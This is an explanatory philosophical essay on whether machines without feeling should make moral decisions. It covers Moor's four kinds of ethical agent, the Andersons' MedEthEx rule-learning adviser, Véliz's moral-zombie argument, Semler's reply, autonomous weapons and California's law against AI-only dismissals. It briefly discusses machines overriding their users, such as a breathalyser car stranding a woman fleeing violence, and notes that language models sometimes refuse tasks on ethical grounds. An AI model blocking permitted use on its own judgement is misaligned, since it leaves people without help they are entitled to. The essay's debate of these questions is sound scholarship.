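# Should artificial moral agents make moral decisions, and when is an agent that feels preferable?

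## Moral agents, moral decisions and feeling

Philosophers and computer scientists in the field of machine ethics ask whether machines can make moral decisions, how engineers might build machines that do, and whether people should hand such decisions over to them. A moral decision here is one that depends on harm, fairness, duty or what somebody deserves. Software already produces outputs of this kind. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists refusing bail, giving a donor organ to another patient and engaging a military target among the outputs an automated system might produce. A judge or surgeon making such a decision usually feels something, such as pity or dread. A machine may feel nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters.

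Semler's (2025) Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes a corporate executive, Camilla, who has to dismiss one of two employees because of budget cuts. Both have strengths and weaknesses, but the reasons for dismissing one of them are stronger, so there is a right answer. Camilla has no time to work it out, and company policy lets her delegate the decision. She could flip a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use an AI system with access to the company's files. Flipping a coin is a bad choice because it has an even chance of picking the wrong person and provides no reasons. Semler stipulates that the assistant manager and the AI system would both pick the employee Camilla herself would have picked, and that either would give good reasons for the choice.

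Arguments about AI often conflate two questions: whether an agent without feeling can judge well, and whether it should be the one to decide if it can. These questions are distinct even when agents with and without feeling are equally accurate. A study of how often a system gets dismissals right is direct evidence of how well it judges, but cannot by itself show that Camilla may hand the decision over to it.

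The philosopher James Moor similarly separates competence from appropriateness in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. He observes that a robot might be competent to choose what a woman eats next, but she would still be justified in wanting to choose for herself. Her objection has nothing to do with feeling, since she would presumably also refuse to let a sympathetic neighbour order for her. A reason to keep a decision for oneself is therefore not a reason to prefer a delegate who feels. Moor also thinks that competence can sometimes be reason enough to let a machine decide. People badly mismanaged the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans, and he thinks a machine that tracked supplies and chose whom to help first might do it more competently and more fairly.

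### Agents and patients

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and, in the full sense of the term, be responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count for their own sake. Most adults are both. An infant is only a patient, because a carer can wrong it through neglect but it does nothing wrong when it keeps the household awake.

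A corporation may be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Some philosophers argue that a company can act wrongly and answer for it, for instance when it conceals a defect in its product. Yet a company, as distinct from its staff and shareholders, does not appear to suffer, so it would not be a moral patient if only beings that feel are. Not everyone accepts that corporations are moral agents, however, and some philosophers do not think a being must feel to be a moral patient. Semler reports that the common view treats every moral agent as a moral patient too, but finds no obvious reason to rule out an exception. A machine that could act morally but felt nothing would be such an exception.

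Semler also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A "deontic" moral agent can do wrong, and a "responsible" moral agent can also bear responsibility for the wrong it does. Under this distinction, a machine could break a moral duty even though nobody could sensibly blame it.

The phrase "artificial moral agent" is ambiguous. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two early writers on machine morality, were interested in systems that behave as if they were moral agents. Other philosophers use the phrase for a machine that would be a genuine moral agent, as an adult human is. Semler thinks a genuine one is possible in principle but judged, in January 2025, that no existing system qualified. One reason was that language models showed a poor grasp of moral knowledge, and evidence of that kind dates quickly. Semler's other reason was that AI systems lack mental states and so cannot act intentionally,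 which better test scores alone would not refute.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor's classification, the best known in the field, has four levels. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) gives a fuller academic version of it.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose behaviour has ethical consequences, whether or not anybody intended them. Examples include a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that reduced the use of exploited children in Qatar's camel races.

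An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples include a cash machine that pays out the right sum and a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are flying too near the ground.

An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the ethically relevant features of many different situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor had to use a fictional example, Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who cannot kill a human even when ordered to.

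A *full ethical agent* makes judgements of this kind and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

Only the top level of the scale involves consciousness, so an explicit ethical agent could weigh one person's claims against another's and feel nothing about either. Moor recommends that researchers try to build this kind of machine. He allows that the difference between an implicit and an explicit agent is sometimes a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent might only act as if it had general principles. That allowance matters more now than it did in 2007. A language model that talks through a dilemma and justifies its answer fits the "as if" description fairly well, but it is quite unclear whether the model holds any principles. The scale nevertheless remains in use, and Czyszczoń (2025)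 has reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018), which criticizes the whole project of building such agents, defines them more narrowly. It defines an artificial moral agent as a robot capable of moral reasoning about a situation without direct, real-time input from a human user, where the reasoning aims at more than safety and security. This definition excludes the watch, the cash machine and the cockpit alarm. It is close to the ordinary idea of a machine that reasons about moral matters and acts on the result without a human deciding each case.

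The same two authors distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly, for example, could hurt someone, so its handlers train it to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Many machines are in the same position, such as a coffee maker in a hospital, which doesn't have a moral role just because people die there.

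### What it means for an agent to feel

"Feeling" here means phenomenal consciousness, the first-person side of experience, such as what pain is like for whoever is in pain. It is easy to confuse with emotion, which also guides attention and behavior. Fear feels like something, but it also directs a person's attention to a threat and prompts them to get away from it. An internal state that guides attention or behavior in this way is a functional emotion, whether or not anyone feels it. Semler imagines an artificial agent that keeps its distance from someone who has stolen from it, much as an angry person would, without feeling any anger. Researchers look for functional emotions in language models, but finding one would not settle whether the model feels it. An *affective agent*, human or artificial, is one whose emotions are felt.

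Empathy divides similarly into cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling something of it oneself. A doctor who can tell from a patient's clipped answers that he is frightened has cognitive empathy. If her stomach tightens as she listens, she also has some affective empathy.

An agent without feeling can have cognitive empathy at most, but this is still useful. It could know that breaking a promise would upset someone, and count this as a reason to keep the promise. Moor suggests that engineers might compensate for a robot's lack of emotion by giving it a theory of human needs and the behavioural signs to watch for, so that it learns by inference what people learn partly through sympathy. Whether a robot could infer everything that people learn through sympathy is an empirical question, which Moor does not claim to have answered.

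### Advising and deciding

Delegating a decision means letting another agent or a device make it, whereas a person who takes advice still makes the decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins illustrate the difference with Corti, an AI system that analyses emergency calls and links patterns in the caller's breathing and speech to the risk of a heart attack. Corti presents its result to the operator, who decides what to do. Although lives are at stake, they argue that the machine has no moral role because a person remains responsible for the decision.

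Factually sound advice is not always enough to make a decision. *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), written by physicians, describes a retired teacher who arrived frightened because an AI symptom checker had flagged a heart rhythm abnormality and favoured an invasive procedure. In conversation, the patient turned out to care most about avoiding a long recovery and staying well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring, which were also well supported by evidence, suited those aims better. The physicians do not think the software made a medical error, but it lacked information about the patient's priorities, which the choice depended on.

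Their title claims more than this case can support. The symptom checker lacked information about the grandchildren, which a system that asked might have obtained. Even with that information, the risks would be the patient's to weigh, and the same objection would apply to a human specialist who tried to impose the procedure.

A system meant only to advise can in practice make the decision, as when a manager approves every automated recommendation unread. California legislated on this on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947. Employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers under the law, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. An employer who relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. Simple approval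 is not enough, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), which gives 1 July 2027 as the date the law takes effect. A companion measure for medicine, Assembly Bill 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes it.

Under the employment law, a Californian Camilla could consult her AI system, but she could not simply let it choose. However, the law requires a human, which is different from requiring an agent that feels. A human manager will normally meet both requirements, so we can't tell from the law which one its supporters care about.

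### What present systems do

In several documented uses, AI officially only advises. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, an AI tool scans hospital records for patients who may need palliative care, which relieves suffering in serious illness. It looks for signs such as pain and stress among family carers, as well as particular diagnoses. Its flags matter morally because there are too few specialists nationally to see every eligible patient, and a flag affects who gets attention first. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI ‘heat map’ driving Mayo’s palliative care expansion* reports that a member of the palliative team monitors the output in real time and that physicians keep the authority to decide. In a randomised trial at the clinic, timely referrals rose by 44%, while readmissions fell by 25% within 60 days and by 28% within 90 days. These good results came from the tool and staff working together,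 so they do not measure how well the software would allocate care alone.

Dismissals are less clear-cut. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* mentions a complaint by Meta employees alleging that the company used biased AI tools that disproportionately picked people who had taken medical leave as candidates for redundancy. It also cites the trade site HR Dive for the figure that one in four managers reportedly uses AI "often or all the time" to help decide whom to cut. The figure is second-hand, and "help decide" could cover anything from tidying up a performance summary to accepting a name from a list. If the figure is roughly right, Camilla's third option is already common in offices.

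Researchers have not settled whether any of these systems feels anything, and they have no agreed test for it. A language model trained on human writing can use the words of grief or sympathy whether or not it feels either. Many accounts of moral agency assume, sometimes without stating it, that a moral agent needs feeling, but Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that it does not.

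People who disagree about Camilla's choice tend to hold one of three views. The first is that a decision-maker needs the relevant information and a sound way of handling it, so a machine that has both may decide, and its lack of emotion could even be an advantage. The second is that a machine without feeling cannot make a moral decision, because moral agency requires either sentience, as Carissa Véliz holds, or the capacity to act for moral reasons, which Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say machines lack. Semler holds the third view, that a machine could be a genuine moral agent without feeling anything, but that some decisions should still go to an agent that feels. This means rejecting Indifference, the principle that there is never a reason to prefer either kind of agent to the other.

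## The case for a decision-maker without emotions

Suppose Camilla is tired, and one of the two employees contradicted her in a meeting last week. Neither fact is relevant to who should lose a job, but either could tip her choice without her noticing. People who would rather give such decisions to a machine without emotions think this happens all the time. A machine doesn't get tired or hold grudges, so it could apply the same standard to every employee at any time of day.

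A decision-maker without emotions might also consider more options than a person would. Wallach (2007) draws on the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who argued that people tend to take the first option they feel comfortable with rather than compare them all. A computer could search many more, as a chess program does, and might find a course of action that nobody had thought of. It could also be free of greed if nobody builds it in, though Wallach warns that agents produced by simulated evolution might acquire it anyway.

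The strongest form of the view accepts that emotions can be useful but holds that good principles are better guides. Sympathy leads a doctor to spend longer with a frightened patient, which is good, but it may also lead her to spend longer with a patient who reminds her of her brother. A principle of giving frightened patients more time would keep the benefit without the favouritism. This argument does not depend on how often experiments show emotion distorting human judgement.

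### The Andersons' argument

The best-known defenders of this position are the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson. They restate it in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's attack on artificial moral agents. The reply's eight contributors write separately and often disagree with one another.

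The Andersons doubt that having feelings is critical to behaving ethically, since people get carried away by their feelings and behave badly. They think it is better to follow an ethical principle than to be subject to "the whims of emotion", and conclude that ethical robots should not have emotions. They add that people evolved to favour themselves and their own group, a bias that designers could leave out of a machine. However, a robot would still have to recognise the feelings of the people around it and respond to them properly, so the Andersons want it to have cognitive empathy without affective empathy.

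This argument is incomplete, because people also behave badly on principle, as when an official enforces a rule that ruins somebody and feels nothing about it. To show that acting on principle is better than acting on emotion, the Andersons need a principle good enough to rely on and a way to build it into a machine. They spent much of the 2000s trying to develop both.

### A program that scores duties

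Their first program, Jeremy, implemented Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains how it worked. For each person affected, the user estimated the pleasure on a scale from 2 to −2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplied the two numbers and added the results. If a grandmother would very likely love an outing (2 × 0.8) and her carer might mildly dislike it (−1 × 0.5), the outing scores 1.1. The program did the sum strictly and gave nobody's friends extra weight. But most ethicists reject utilitarianism because it can permit killing one person to save five.

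The team turned to W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition. The team objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, and wanted a rule for settling the conflicts.

MedEthEx, their medical adviser, learned such a rule for one dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended. The health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment. Each option gets a score from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) for each of three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

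In one case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. Trying again to persuade him scores +1 for avoiding harm, +1 for doing good and −1 for autonomy, since it does not defer to his wishes at once. Accepting his refusal scores −1, −1 and +1, in the same order. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal would score +2 for autonomy, but this one rests on a delusion. Subtracting the scores for accepting from those for trying again gives +2, +2 and −2.

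The team trained the program on this case and three others, with the following differences between trying again and accepting:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
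| Chemotherapy, because he believes he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Safe surgery on a facial growth, from what his doctor takes to be depression | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

The program then used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical conditions that cover every correct example and no incorrect one. The conditions it found for this dilemma mean that the health worker should try again if the autonomy figure is −2, meaning the refusal is not fully autonomous, and either the harm figure is at least +1 or the benefit figure is at least +3. The cancer patient meets the autonomy and harm conditions, so the health worker should go back to him.

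If the same man fully understood his illness and wanted to spend his last months at home without treatment, accepting his choice would score +2 for autonomy. The difference would become −3, and the rule would leave the decision with him however high the other two figures were.

Four training cases were enough to produce a rule covering all 18 possible combinations of scores in the dilemma. Anderson and colleagues found it philosophically interesting that it takes less harm than benefit to justify challenging a patient, which fits Ross's view that avoiding harm is the stronger duty.

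The rule is sensible, and a tired doctor could reasonably follow it. But most of the difficulty lies in the scoring. Somebody has to work out whether the man is deluded or has made up his mind, and the program could only help by asking questions. The right answers in the table also came from people (the project's own ethicist and two published bioethicists), and the team describes these answers as intuitions. If sympathy for the man with the facial growth helped to shape the ethicists' answer, it also helped to shape the rule. MedEthEx shows that a machine can apply a principle without emotion, but it doesn't show that emotion contributed nothing to the principle.

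### What came after

MedEthEx never got beyond an early prototype, and Anderson and colleagues report no trial with doctors or patients. The Andersons went on to build GenEth, a more general tool for extracting principles from experts' judgements. A later medical adviser, *METHAD*, used the same four principles of medical ethics as MedEthEx but replaced its logical rules with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose nodes represent features of the case and whose links represent causal influence.

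A health worker who wants advice from a machine today is more likely to describe the case to a general-purpose language model, which will discuss almost any dilemma without requiring scores. That range is very useful, but it weakens the Andersons' argument, because they based their case for trusting such machines on transparency and consistency. Anyone can read MedEthEx's rule and check it against the table, but nobody can inspect a language model's principle this way, if it has one. The model may also change its answer when a user rewords the question, and it has learned from human writing, which is full of the favouritism that the Andersons hoped to leave out. A machine that lacks anger can therefore still be biased, which was the Meta employees' complaint about redundancy tools.

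The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu have proposed an artificial moral adviser that would depend less on experts' agreement. It is modelled on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts, has no stake in the outcome and is dispassionate and consistent. The adviser would be just as detached but would start from the user's own values, so two users with the same problem could get different advice. This is a clever way round moral disagreement, but a user with bad values would get consistent advice on how to act on them unless somebody limited which values the adviser accepts.

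### Machines in war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin applies the argument to the battlefield, where fear and anger can do the most damage. He argues that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than human soldiers. People did not evolve for combat, and in a lecture reported by the Naval Postgraduate School, he listed fear, hate and revenge among the emotions that affect how soldiers fight.

Arkin's best argument is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot because waiting could cost him his life. A robot has no life to lose, so its designers can have it hold fire until it confirms that the figure is armed, accepting the risk to the robot to protect civilians. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* gives further reasons from Arkin. Machines could combine information from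 more sources before firing, and robots serving alongside soldiers could record and report abuses by either side, which might discourage such abuses.

Arkin rightly compares his machines with real soldiers under fire. But his claim is about what machines could eventually do, and much of it depends on perception. A robot without hatred will still kill a shepherd if it mistakes him for a gunman. The absence of emotion can also be easy to undo. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who contributed to Poulsen and colleagues' reply, describes an experiment in which he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code.

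Arkin's own designs retain some of the functions of emotions. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe a system in which one module enforces the rules of war and another tightens the constraints based on the results of earlier actions. They also cite his work on coding a functional equivalent of guilt. This suggests that even the case for unemotional soldiers allows for a mechanism that functions like remorse, whether or not the machine feels it.

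None of this would satisfy a critic who thinks a machine should not decide to kill people even if it does so accurately. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concludes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the theoretical case that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

### Which reasons survive

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents, rejected all of them, and called for a moratorium on selling robots with supposed ethical reasoning skills. They were right to reject some of these reasons.

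Predicting that artificial moral agents are inevitable doesn't justify building them, since people can predict things they oppose. The Andersons reply that autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically are inevitable. That is true, but it only shows that somebody should make these machines behave well. Public trust is also a weak reason to build moral agents because, as Winfield points out, nobody has run the field trials that would show whether ethical reasoning makes people trust a robot more. Formosa and Ryan, who support building these agents, accept that trust doesn't settle the matter either way.

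The hope that moral machines would refuse to take part in wrongdoing is also a weak reason to build them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking and needs to escape a violent partner, but her car's breathalyser stops it from starting. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car with no grasp of ethics would strand her too, while one that could weigh her situation might let her drive. This is a fair reply, but it supports flexibility more than policing users. Erica Neely, another of the eight contributors, calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason", since people can misuse almost any object.

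Preventing harm is a much better reason. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that safety features, such as the sensor that stops a lift door closing on somebody, are enough. But Formosa and Ryan point out that a robot may have to rescue someone, choose between two people's safety, or weigh safety against another value, which a sensor cannot do. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the joint reply, imagines a weak but clear-headed patient who decides to stop eating. Her robot carer keeps feeding her without injuring her, so it is safe but arguably does her a serious wrong.

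Formosa and Ryan's favourite example, a self-driving car about to crash, is less convincing. They say the car could weigh moral considerations in a moment when a human driver would only react. However, engineers and lawmakers can do that weighing years in advance, and Alejandro Rosas, who also favours artificial moral agents, thinks such cars should simply comply with the law. The care home is a better example because nobody can list every situation beforehand. Even there, the Andersons would have a robot contact the doctor if a patient's drinking became worrying. The reason for letting a machine make moral decisions therefore still applies where safety is not enough and no suitable person is available in time, which may be fairly often when there is a shortage of carers.

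Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also deny that building these machines would teach us about human morality, because people do not reason in the way ethical theories prescribe. Formosa and Ryan counter with the rule that MedEthEx extracted from experts' judgements. One rule from four cases is modest evidence, enough to justify research but not to justify putting the machine in charge of a ward.

The remaining reason, that machines would be better at morality than we are, is the only one on the list that depends on their being unemotional. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" presupposes a standard of moral truth, that emotions may be a necessary part of moral judgement, and that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer that a machine can improve on a human decision without anyone settling the nature of moral truth. They are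 right, since we don't need a theory of moral truth to criticise a manager for dismissing someone out of spite. They also reply that even if people need emotions for good judgement, a machine that works differently might not. That is possible, but they do not show that any machine has good moral judgement without emotions. As for skill, they think it would be perverse to refuse better decisions just so that people could go on making worse ones, although they would still limit how much we hand over.

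In 2019 Winfield, who has built simple ethical robots, rejected the idea that a robot can resolve ethical dilemmas better than a human. He was judging laboratory prototypes, so his conclusion doesn't settle what current systems can do. In jobs where people agree on what counts as a good decision, and where bad decisions usually come from tiredness or favouritism, a machine with neither could still do better than a human.

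### What the view assumes

The first condition is demanding. The Andersons accept that a program can learn a principle only where experts agree about cases, and they would not let machines act alone where experts disagree. This restriction is sensible, but it limits machines to the decisions people need least help with. Rosas is more optimistic because human rights and democratic law already provide much agreement to build on. That agreement is mostly about what nobody may do to anyone, however. Camilla's company could respect every human right and still not know which of two decent employees to dismiss.

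The view also assumes that a good outcome is all we want from a decision-maker. Outcome here has to include respect for people's wishes, as it does in MedEthEx, as well as their health. Ben Byford, who presents a podcast on machine ethics, states this assumption in his part of Poulsen and colleagues' reply. He says that a machine may not understand morality, but "we come to the same outcome either way", so he considers the argument over whether it is really moral to be semantic.

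Someone who only wants the right employee dismissed can agree with Byford. But the man with cancer may want whoever comes back to argue with him about his treatment to have some idea of what it is like to think about dying, or to feel bad if the advice turns out to be wrong. A defender of the unemotional machine has to tell him either that he is mistaken to want these things or that a better decision is worth going without them.

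## The case that a machine without feeling cannot make a moral decision

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that a being that has never felt anything cannot make a moral decision at all. If she is right, a machine that came back to argue with the cancer patient would only be producing the sentences that a moral adviser might produce. His wish for somebody who knows what dread is like would then be more than a preference about service. A defender of the unemotional machine could disagree and treat it as just such a preference, like wanting a doctor who isn't in a hurry.

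### Véliz's moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel neither pleasure nor guilt. Its behaviour would affect people, but so do hurricanes, which nobody considers moral agents. She thinks algorithms already resemble zombies in some of their tasks, such as selecting job candidates or estimating how likely somebody is to commit a crime.

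What zombies and algorithms lack, according to Véliz, is sentience, the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. This is slightly narrower than phenomenal consciousness, since a being might conceivably see colours without anything ever feeling good or bad to it. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. A moral agent has to be morally responsible for what it does, which means that it answers to others for its conduct and can deserve praise or blame.
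2. Moral responsibility requires moral understanding. The agent has to recognise other people's claims and act on them because they matter.
3. Understanding what it means to inflict pain requires knowing from experience what pain is like.
4. A being that feels nothing has no such knowledge. It also cannot value anything, and a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
5. So a being that feels nothing is not a moral agent, however well it behaves.

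On Moor's scale, an explicit ethical agent works out what to do without being conscious. Véliz thinks nothing could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience. If she is right, explicit and full ethical agents are the same thing, and the scale has one level too many.

The fourth step contains a claim about knowledge and a claim about motivation, and Véliz gives an example for each. For knowledge, she imagines a woman asking a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. For motivation, she imagines a robot that sees somebody struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. She thinks the struggle gives the robot an instruction but not a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve anyone's aching arms. People imagine the consequences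 of what they are about to do and flinch at the thought of injuring someone. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, so sentiments must. Without sentiments, a machine's values would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, much as they are in MedEthEx.

Some of Véliz's other evidence reflects the algorithms of 2021. For-profit colleges in the United States used programs to find potential customers in the poorest postcodes who had clicked on payday loan advertisements. These programs could not wonder whether it was right to prey on such people, and Véliz says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. This no longer describes how algorithms behave, since a language model can now change its answer when a user gives it a reason, and models sometimes refuse a task on ethical grounds. Véliz could reply that a moral zombie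 would do all of this too, but then her argument would rest only on the absence of feeling.

Véliz considers the objection that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. She replies that a programmer can only give a machine proxies for moral reasons. A program instructed not to make people cry would not vaccinate children, and adding an exception for vaccines only produces a slightly better proxy. This is a good objection to rigid rules, but its connection to sentience is unclear, since a person who can feel pain would make the same mistake by following the same rule. Véliz also worries that calling machines moral agents would let the people who build them escape blame. That is a reason to be careful about how we talk, but it doesn't affect whether a machine could be a moral agent.

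### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) support the same conclusion with two objections to autonomous weapons, which they think many earlier critics had failed to supply. The first is that nobody can reduce morality to a code, so nobody can program a machine to exercise moral judgement. The second is that morality sometimes requires the right intentions, and a machine cannot act for the right reasons even if it makes the right choice.

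Suppose an official grants someone asylum because she would be in danger at home. A colleague grants an identical application because the applicant's cousin has bribed him. Both applicants are safe, but only the first official acted for the reason that made the decision right. On this view, a machine that approved the application would have neither a corrupt motive nor a good one.

This objection concerns how the decision was made, so Byford's remark that we get the same outcome either way doesn't answer it. Still, an applicant whose life depended on the result might reasonably prefer a reliable machine to a kind official who often makes mistakes. Acting for the right reasons has some value, but the objection doesn't establish how much accuracy we should give up for it.

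Semler points out that the argument about codes concerns how people program machines, not whether the machines are conscious. An unfeeling agent might deliberate without a moral rulebook, as people do. The objection applies less to language models than to MedEthEx, because language models learn from examples of human writing rather than from a short list of moral rules. Whether language models act for reasons is a harder question, and it depends on what acting for a reason requires.

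### Four capacities without consciousness

In her main argument against Véliz, Semler considers four capacities that standard accounts of moral agency require and concludes that none of them depends on phenomenal consciousness.

Moral agents have to act intentionally, which on the standard theory of action means that their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. Many of these states don't feel like anything. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country relies on that belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but holding it doesn't feel like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either. Semler's examples all involve people who have other feelings, so they can't show that a being with no feelings at all could have beliefs. To show that, she relies on the leading theories of belief, which explain it in terms of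 representation, patterns of behaviour or causal role, without appealing to feeling.

Semler's account of desire also challenges Véliz's use of Hume. A popular modern version of Hume's view defines desire as whatever combines with belief to produce action. If that is all a desire is, an unfeeling machine could want a stranger to be well off, and this desire would supply the motivation that belief alone lacks. Semler adds that such a machine might have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires. To resist this argument, Véliz has to claim, as she does, that nothing matters to a being unless it feels drawn to what it wants, but this is close to what she set out to prove.

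Moral agents also need moral concepts, such as pain and wrongness. A person can have the concept of sandpaper, and know that sandpaper is rough, without having touched any. Semler thinks we similarly have a third-personal concept of pain, which we use to think about other people's pain. A machine with only that concept wouldn't know what pain feels like, but it would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for it to work out its obligations.

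The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares a being without moral emotions to a blind woman whose device identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can make many correct inferences about colour, but he thinks she cannot grasp how colours connect to moods, because that connection depends on how the colours look. Semler replies that the woman could still learn that blue makes people calm, and the neural explanation for this. It would be strange to say that she had no concept of red just because some inferences were harder for her.

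To be responsive to moral reasons, an agent has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, count them for or against an action, and change its decision when the reasons change. Semler imagines a man choosing between two ways home, where the quicker one would injure a bystander. The man has to notice the bystander and treat the injury as a reason to take the longer way, and he should be free to take the quicker one if there is no bystander. Véliz thinks he must also feel moved by the prospect of the injury. Semler agrees that people often do, but people also follow their reasoning when they feel little or when their feelings oppose it. If we learned that someone's long record of sensible moral decisions had involved no feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

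The last capacity is moral understanding, which goes beyond giving reasons the right weight. On the account Semler borrows from the philosopher Alison Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. These are all reasoning abilities. A student who could do these things for promises would understand something about promising, even if nobody had ever broken a promise to her.

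Semler admits that this part of her case is speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She relies on examples of people who understand what they have not experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that somebody is one, and people can see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. But all these people feel something, and Véliz already allows for such cases: she says that a woman who has never given birth can empathise with another in labour, provided she has some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. The examples therefore don't settle whether a moral agent needs that minimum.

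### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they are a useful test of the third step in Véliz's argument. A woman with this condition can know that breaking a man's arm is wrong, see that he is screaming and wants the pain to stop, and regret having caused it. If she broke his arm on purpose, it would be absurd to excuse her on the grounds that she didn't understand what she was doing. So if Véliz means that only people who have felt physical pain can understand what it is to inflict it, she is wrong.

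Véliz can avoid this by relying on her weaker claim. The woman has presumably felt grief, fear and disappointment, so she has some sense of what it is for an experience to be bad. But she can't learn from grief what someone else's burn feels like. At most, grief gives her the general idea of something being bad for the person going through it, and Semler asks why a being couldn't learn this from other people.

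Semler also thinks that extrapolating from one's own experience is unreliable. Having been sad now and then isn't enough to understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it is. Semler is right about the details of depression, but ordinary sadness may still teach a person that low moods are bad to be in. A being that had never found anything bad would have to take that on trust. But people act competently on much that they take on trust, so it isn't obvious that this being would fail to understand its obligations.

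Settling the matter would take a being that had never felt anything and still understood why harming people is wrong. No human fits that description. A machine might appear to, but Véliz would say that it was imitating understanding, while Semler could say that it understood. More evidence about its behaviour would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

Véliz's closest evidence concerns psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss morality fluently while feeling little remorse or sympathy. Psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and she suggests that insensitivity to one's own pain may contribute to insensitivity to other people's. But this is only a correlation. If insensitivity to pain were enough to make people callous, those who feel no physical pain at all should be among the most callous, and Véliz gives no evidence that they are. Semler notes that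 psychopaths also have trouble governing their behaviour rationally, which could explain their failings equally well. It is also possible that psychopaths are moral agents who behave badly.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, gives a different argument against the requirement. People competently judge which beings are moral agents without knowing which non-human beings are conscious, so consciousness cannot be one of the conditions they apply. This is less convincing than Semler's argument because we have had very little practice judging non-humans. Almost everyone we confidently treat as a moral agent is human, and we take it for granted that other humans are conscious.

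Semler claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to people who think consciousness is necessary, and that seems about right. Her argument will not persuade anyone who thinks responsibility consists partly in feeling emotions such as guilt. To convince everyone else, Véliz needs to explain what a minimal experience of pain adds to knowing that pain is bad and wanting to prevent it.

### Harm without a wrong

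Even if an unfeeling machine could be a moral agent, the system in Camilla's office might not be one. Semler thinks no existing system is a moral agent, and that Camilla would therefore do something wrong by letting the system decide whom to dismiss. Unlike the coin, the system is reliable, and it differs from the assistant manager only in not being a moral agent.

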